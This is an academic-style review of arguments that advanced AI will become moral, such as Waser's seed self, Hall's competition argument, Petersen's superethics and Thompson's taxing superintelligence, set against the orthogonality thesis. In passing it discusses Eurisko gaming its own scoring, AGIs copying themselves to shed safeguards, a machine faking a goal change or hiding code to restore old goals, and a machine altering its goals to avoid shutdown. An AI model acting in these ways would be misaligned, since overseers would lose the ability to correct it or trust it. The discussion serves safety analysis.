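Waser's fullest plan for building the duty in is the "seed self" of his 2014 paper, a machine that starts with just enough ability to learn what a typical human learner would and improves itself from there. Its main aim would be to "suppress or regulate selfishness and make cooperative social life possible", which is how the psychologist Jonathan Haidt describes what morality does. To support this aim, Waser wanted the seed self to have moral emotions that it could not modify and that could overrule its calculations. He observed that guilt and shame often save people from greed and addiction because people can't switch them off.

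He supported this with a story about Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that invented its own rules of thumb and scored their worth. One rule reached nearly the highest possible score, and at first Lenat could not see why. The rule was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Since Eurisko could rewrite any safeguard in its code, Lenat finally blocked it from changing a small part of the code.

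Protected code was enough for Eurisko, but an AGI would have more ways to get around it. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that an AGI with a built-in reluctance to improve itself quickly could keep the reluctance and make a copy that lacks it. The seed self could get rid of guilt in the same way, unless it felt guilty about making the copy. Its builders would therefore have to foresee that case and others like it. Yudkowsky had also warned that sealing off a goal system would not work in the long term.

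Fox's argument against a change of heart partly supports Waser here. If a machine has reason to protect its present goals, then an AGI whose final goal is to cooperate has reason to protect that goal too. The argument works less well for rational universal benevolence, which limits what an AGI may do in pursuit of its other goals. An AGI that mainly wants to study prime numbers has a reason to remove the limit if it keeps the AGI from using a good site for its computers. Making cooperation the main aim, as in the seed self, is safer.

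The builders would also have to specify the aim. Waser suggested scoring an action by its effect on seven things that other individuals need for almost any goal: self-improvement, rationality and integrity, protection from fraud, survival, efficiency, community, and reproduction. He did not assign them weights. If an AGI's power plant would make thousands of people's lives more efficient but deprive one farmer of his community, the score would depend entirely on how much efficiency and community each count. Waser hoped to quantify justice later, but the farmer would need that done before the AGI decided whether to build the plant.

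Friendly AI faces the same difficulties. It also needs someone to state a goal correctly and keep it fixed while the machine rewrites itself. Waser objected that Yudkowsky's design would work only if nothing outside interfered, the top goal contained no contradiction, and nothing could replace that goal by accident or malice. The seed self's main aim needs much the same protection. The seed self's emotions might catch some errors that a single goal would let through, if the builders get the emotions right too.

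## Other arguments that AGI will become moral, and how they compare with Waser's

Writers other than Waser have also expected advanced machines to treat people well, even if nobody makes human welfare the machines' only goal. They disagree about why. Some rely on competition among machines, some on self-interest, some on what reason requires of any agent, and one on how a machine would have to work out its own goals. The power objection is serious for arguments that rely on self-interest, but it does not apply to some of the others.

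### Competition and self-interest

Hall, in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his 2007 book *Beyond AI*, expected about ten years to pass between the first AGIs and ones much more capable than humans, and a wide variety of machines to exist by then. These machines would rewrite themselves and design their successors, so a virtue that put them at a disadvantage would tend to disappear. He therefore advised builders to start with traits that a self-improving machine would have no reason to discard, such as knowledge of game theory and the ability to guarantee its own honesty. He also included self-interest, because a creature that doesn't care what happens to it is hard to punish.

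The key premise is that the traits that help an AGI survive among other AGIs also make it treat humans well. Hall's evidence was partly historical. Over 40,000 years, people have gone from constant tribal warfare to living mostly at peace in societies that span continents, though their genes have hardly changed. He thought the main reason was that they had become smarter. But the people who made peace were roughly equals. Hall acknowledged that AIs might differ in ability much more than people do, which could cancel the evolutionary pressure to return favours. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention a worse possibility, that competition would favour the AGIs least burdened with goals such as respecting human values.

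Hall thought that trade would still give the strong a reason to deal with the weak. Suppose you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, and your neighbour Joe can make only one of either. You spend an eight-hour day making widgets, Joe spends his making doohickeys, and you give him 12 widgets for his eight doohickeys. Without the trade, you would have needed an extra half-hour to make what you end up with, and Joe would have needed an extra four hours. You both gain, even though you are better at making both goods.

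The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that Joe can live on what he earns and that you can't replace him with someone better. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the economic historian Gregory Clark on Britain's working horses, whose number fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million by 1924. Clark wrote that there was always some wage at which the horses could have kept their jobs, but that it was too low to pay for their feed.

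Hall had a better answer than Waser to the problem of secret cheating. Hall argued that an AGI that expects to live indefinitely would have to hide a crime indefinitely, and that one that can open its code to inspection can prove it is honest. But detection matters only if whoever discovers the crime can stop or punish the AGI.

Sotala and Yampolskiy treat the views of the computer scientist James Gips and the philosopher Laszlo Versenyi as similar to Waser's. Versenyi wanted "wise robots" that would recognize how far their own well-being depended on cooperating with humans and act accordingly. The self-interest argument relies on that dependence. If it ended, a wise robot would recognize this too and would lose that reason to cooperate.

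Turchin (2021) addressed *Message to Any Future AI* to the AGI itself, and looked for selfish reasons to spare humans that would hold even if humans could not threaten it. For example, the AGI can't be sure that it isn't in a simulation whose makers are testing how it treats humans. Sparing humans would also take few of its resources, since a millionth of a galaxy-wide AI's resources would equal the energy of 100,000 stars. Hidden testers might reward ruthlessness instead, but Turchin replied that only an AGI that spares humanity can change its mind later. That is a reason to wait, but waiting is risky for the AGI if people might build a rival. Turchin estimated that publishing the message improved humanity's chances of survival by something like 1%.

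### Reason and the search for goals

András Kornai relied on the philosopher Alan Gewirth's "principle of generic consistency". Gewirth argued, roughly, that anyone who acts for a purpose needs freedom and some well-being to do so, and must therefore claim a right to both. This claim rests only on being an agent with purposes, so consistency requires granting the same right to every other agent. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Kornai suggested that if Gewirth was correct, AGIs would respect humanity's rights, and any that didn't would lose out to those that did.

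If the argument works, the AGI's strength is irrelevant, because a stronger agent would still be contradicting itself. The doubtful step is from needing something to claiming a right to it. Omohundro's chess robot needs electricity and may fight anyone who cuts off its power, but it never has to think that people *ought* to leave it on, so it doesn't contradict itself when it cuts off someone else. Kornai's point about losing out is a claim about competition that doesn't follow from Gewirth's argument, since an inconsistent machine might still win.

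The philosopher Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, also gave an argument that does not depend on anyone's power. It runs:

1. A complex goal has too many details for anyone to program in advance. Even "maximize paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that can never hold paper because no paper is left.
2. The machine must therefore learn what its final goal is.
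3. It can't do this by checking the goal against some further goal, because that would then be its real final goal. It has to look for the version of the goal that fits best with everything else it believes and wants.
4. A coherent machine cares whether its future selves will carry out its plans. But software can copy and split itself, so there is no sharp line between a future self and a separate successor with the same purpose.
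5. The same reasoning applies backwards to the machine's designers, and from them to other people. To settle its own goal, the machine has to reconcile everyone's.

The paperclip machine would consider why people wanted paperclips and make useful ones. Petersen thought reconciling all creatures' goals in this way is plausibly the same thing as ethical reasoning. The outcome resembles Waser's third rule, which counts everyone's goals equally, but the machine reaches it without needing anyone's help.

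Step 5 is the weakest step, and Petersen added it to premises he took mostly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A woman may know that her parents hoped she would run the family bakery, and that she got her character from them, without making their hope one of her own goals. Petersen put the chance that superintelligences will automatically be "superethical" at about 30%. He also conceded that his argument might not cover a machine with a simple goal that its builders had specified exactly.

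### Whether Waser thought Friendly AI was inevitable

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, cite Waser's 2008 paper for the view that Friendly AI is "essentially inevitable" because greater intelligence goes with greater cooperation. They contrast him with Hugo de Garis, who in their account thought Friendly AI essentially impossible. They take neither side, because they doubt that anyone can be very certain how minds far more intelligent than ours would behave. Instead, they look for ways to improve the odds of Friendliness, such as teaching an AGI ethics in stages and creating a mutually supportive community of AGIs. Their doubt applies to a forecast like Waser's as much as to the proof of Friendliness that Yudkowsky hoped for.

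Sotala and Yampolskiy read Waser differently. In a footnote to their discussion of people who think AGI needs no special precautions, they mention the argument that superior intelligence inevitably brings more moral behaviour, and refer readers to the group of writers that includes Waser and Hall. But they add that these writers do consider AGI risk worth worrying about.

The survey's reading is fairer. The full title of Waser's 2008 paper ends with "as a Road to Safe Artificial Intelligence", which suggests he didn't think safety was inevitable. In the abstract of his 2014 paper, he warned that a machine self without a good blueprint could pose an existential risk to humanity. Goertzel and Pitt had some basis for their wording, since Waser called ethics an attractor in 2008 and a "stable attractor" in *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality*. But a system can do a lot of damage before it reaches an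 attractor. "Friendly AI" is also the wrong name for his prediction that machines with goals of their own would cooperate.

Hall didn't think AIs would automatically be virtuous either. He thought someone would almost certainly build a superhuman psychopath. According to Turchin, he also wrote an open letter to future AIs urging them "not to ditch the clunky, preliminary, primitive consciences" that people had given them.

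### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known objection to the idea that intelligence brings morality is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom (2012) stated it in *The Superintelligent Will*, using "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could have enormous skill at these and use it only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The thesis is qualified with "almost" because there are a few exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so doesn't stay intelligent for long. It covers which minds are possible, but not which ones people are likely to build.

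Someone who argues from self-interest can accept all of this. A machine that counts sand needs electricity and is better off without enemies, so Waser's 2008 argument applies to it as much as to any other machine. When he denied on LessWrong that intelligence can go with any values, he therefore took on a harder claim than his argument required. Hall can accept the thesis too, since he can say that machines with terrible goals are possible but will lose.

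Kornai cannot accept it so easily, because on his view reason itself rules out some ways of treating others. Bostrom anticipated this kind of objection. He argued that even if there are moral facts that would motivate any fully rational agent who grasped them, a machine might plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. Kornai could answer, perhaps correctly, that such a machine is not fully rational, but it would be just as dangerous. For his argument to give any assurance of safety, he would have to show that builders can't produce the planning skill without the rest of rationality.

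Petersen's disagreement with Bostrom is narrower and concerns an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain on Wednesday. Bostrom thought this man might be irrational in some sense but could still be excellent at planning. Petersen replied with Sharon Street's version, in which a woman named Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. She knows she will want to cancel when the day comes, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her there. Petersen concluded that Hortense plans badly because her goals are bad, and that nobody can cleanly separate the two faults.

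Petersen seems right about Hortense, but her goals change twice a week, while the sand counter wants the same thing every day. He also mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's point that a perfectly coherent Caligula could seek to maximize suffering, which is why Petersen needed the further steps about successors and designers.

Dung defended the thesis against Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who argued that humans can reconsider their goals on moral grounds and that a superintelligence should be able to as well. Dung accepted that a superintelligence might have both the moral knowledge and the ability to revise its goals, but argued that it would usually have no reason to do so. For example, a footballer who wants his team to win has a reason to keep that desire, because without it he might join the other side. Dung also gave some tentative reasons to expect the thesis to hold for a superintelligence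 built with methods like today's machine learning, especially reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it.

This is a good answer to Müller and Cannon, and to anyone who expects moral knowledge to be enough. It is less effective against Petersen, whose machine is still working out its goal and so has nothing definite to protect. Dung also limited the claim to "most situations", and one of the exceptions helps Waser.

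### Changing goals to win trust

Bostrom noted that an agent might miss out on good deals because potential partners can't trust it to keep its commitments. Such an agent could have a reason to make keeping them a final goal, and to let others verify the change. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) developed this idea in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, with a story about a machine that cares only about paperclips.

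When the machine reaches human-level intelligence, it realizes that its programmers will probably turn it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would know it had no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. It therefore rewrites its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes, and makes its code easier to read so that they can check the change. This makes sense by its old goals, because a machine that cares half as much about paperclips will make far more of them than one that is turned off. It later extends its concern to humanity as a whole, so it no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips by the time it is strong enough to do so.

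This may be the most useful addition to Waser's argument. It bears on both the power objection and Fox's doubt that a machine that is kind for gain would come to value kindness itself. In the story, the machine's selfish goals give it a reason to change those goals, and the change lasts after it is no longer weak.

However, Miller and colleagues set three conditions for such a change. The AGI must expect the change to serve its old goals, it must care how others will treat it, and those others must be able to see its goals at least in part. An AGI that is far stronger than any other agent fails the second condition, and Miller and colleagues accept that the orthogonality thesis then applies in full. (They dispute only a strong version of the thesis, that almost any intelligence can be combined with almost any goal in *every* environment.) The change would therefore have to happen while people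 still had some power over the AGI, and a machine that improved very quickly might skip that stage.

The third condition is also a problem. The machine would do better still if it could fake the change, or plant a hidden program that later restored its old goals. People cannot yet reliably read a neural network's goals, so they might not notice.

The new goals need not be kind, either. For similar reasons, an AGI might make itself a more convincing blackmailer, or make itself unwilling to accept less than $80 when splitting $100. Miller and colleagues also considered many evenly matched AGIs competing at the edge of survival. Each would give increasing weight to influencing the others, until almost nothing of its original goals was left. Hall hoped that competition would produce good partners, and here it might, but for other AGIs rather than for people. If people had no effect on an AGI's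 survival, it would have no more reason to keep caring about them than about paperclips.

### A superintelligence that taxes people

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, asked how much restraint self-interest could produce if the machine's goals never improved. His superintelligence gives human welfare no weight at all. It wants zinc to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc. If a government can punish theft, and punishing it costs people less than putting up with it, the machine buys the zinc. Thompson then takes that protection away and considers three cases:

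| Case | If the machine is patient enough | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Equally strong rivals exist, and people can move | It takes part of the zinc each round, and people stay | It takes everything once, and people move some production to a rival that takes less |
| People have no way out | It taxes them each round but leaves enough to keep them producing | It takes everything, round after round |
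| The machine has only one chance to deal with them | It pays in advance for zinc they have yet to produce | It ignores them, and they produce only enough for themselves |

The first two cases have the same mathematics as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with theft in place of defection. In an invented example, the machine gets 10 by taking everything in one round, 6 each round by taking a share, and 2 in each later round after it has ruined people or driven them away. The threshold is (10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = 1/2, so the machine takes only a share if it values the next round at least half as much as the present one. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan.

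The result depends on the assumption that the machine loses something in later rounds if it ruins people. Thompson supports this assumption with comparative advantage. Even a machine that produces zinc better than humans may prefer to leave that work to them and use its computing power for harder problems. But if it could remove people, replace them with cheap robots and get 8 a round from then on, taking everything would yield more in the first round and in every later one. A more patient machine would then have even more reason to do it.

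In the third case, a machine can't steal the zinc it wants because people haven't produced it yet. Thompson adapted this case from the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa. People produce only what they need, so robbing them isn't worth the trouble, and a machine that wants more zinc has to pay first. This protects what people make but not the land they live on, since refusing to produce zinc wouldn't deter a machine that wants their valley for a solar plant. Thompson suggests that people could pay a self-sufficient machine to limit the harm it does, but they would need something it wanted and couldn't take.

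Thompson describes human welfare as getting worse in each case, but his own payoffs only partly fit that description. People do lose when the machine stops buying zinc and starts taking a share. If the machine is patient, they lose the same amount in the first and second cases. They are worse off in the second only if it is impatient, because they can't escape. In the third case, a patient machine pays them, which gives them the highest payoff in the model, and an impatient one leaves them poor but doesn't rob them.

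Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the machine, they cannot leave, and the machine is short-sighted. If his assumptions hold, this supports Waser's belief that foresight can restrain a powerful machine that doesn't care about anyone. But it supports only a much weaker conclusion than Waser's. In the first two cases the machine never trades with people, because taking a share without paying is always more profitable. Thompson calls it a "rational autocrat", and adds that if it enslaved people it would give them food, healthcare and education when that raised their output. Rational universal benevolence forbids forcing others into a life they would disagree with, and Thompson's machine could do that to everyone while perfectly following its own interests.
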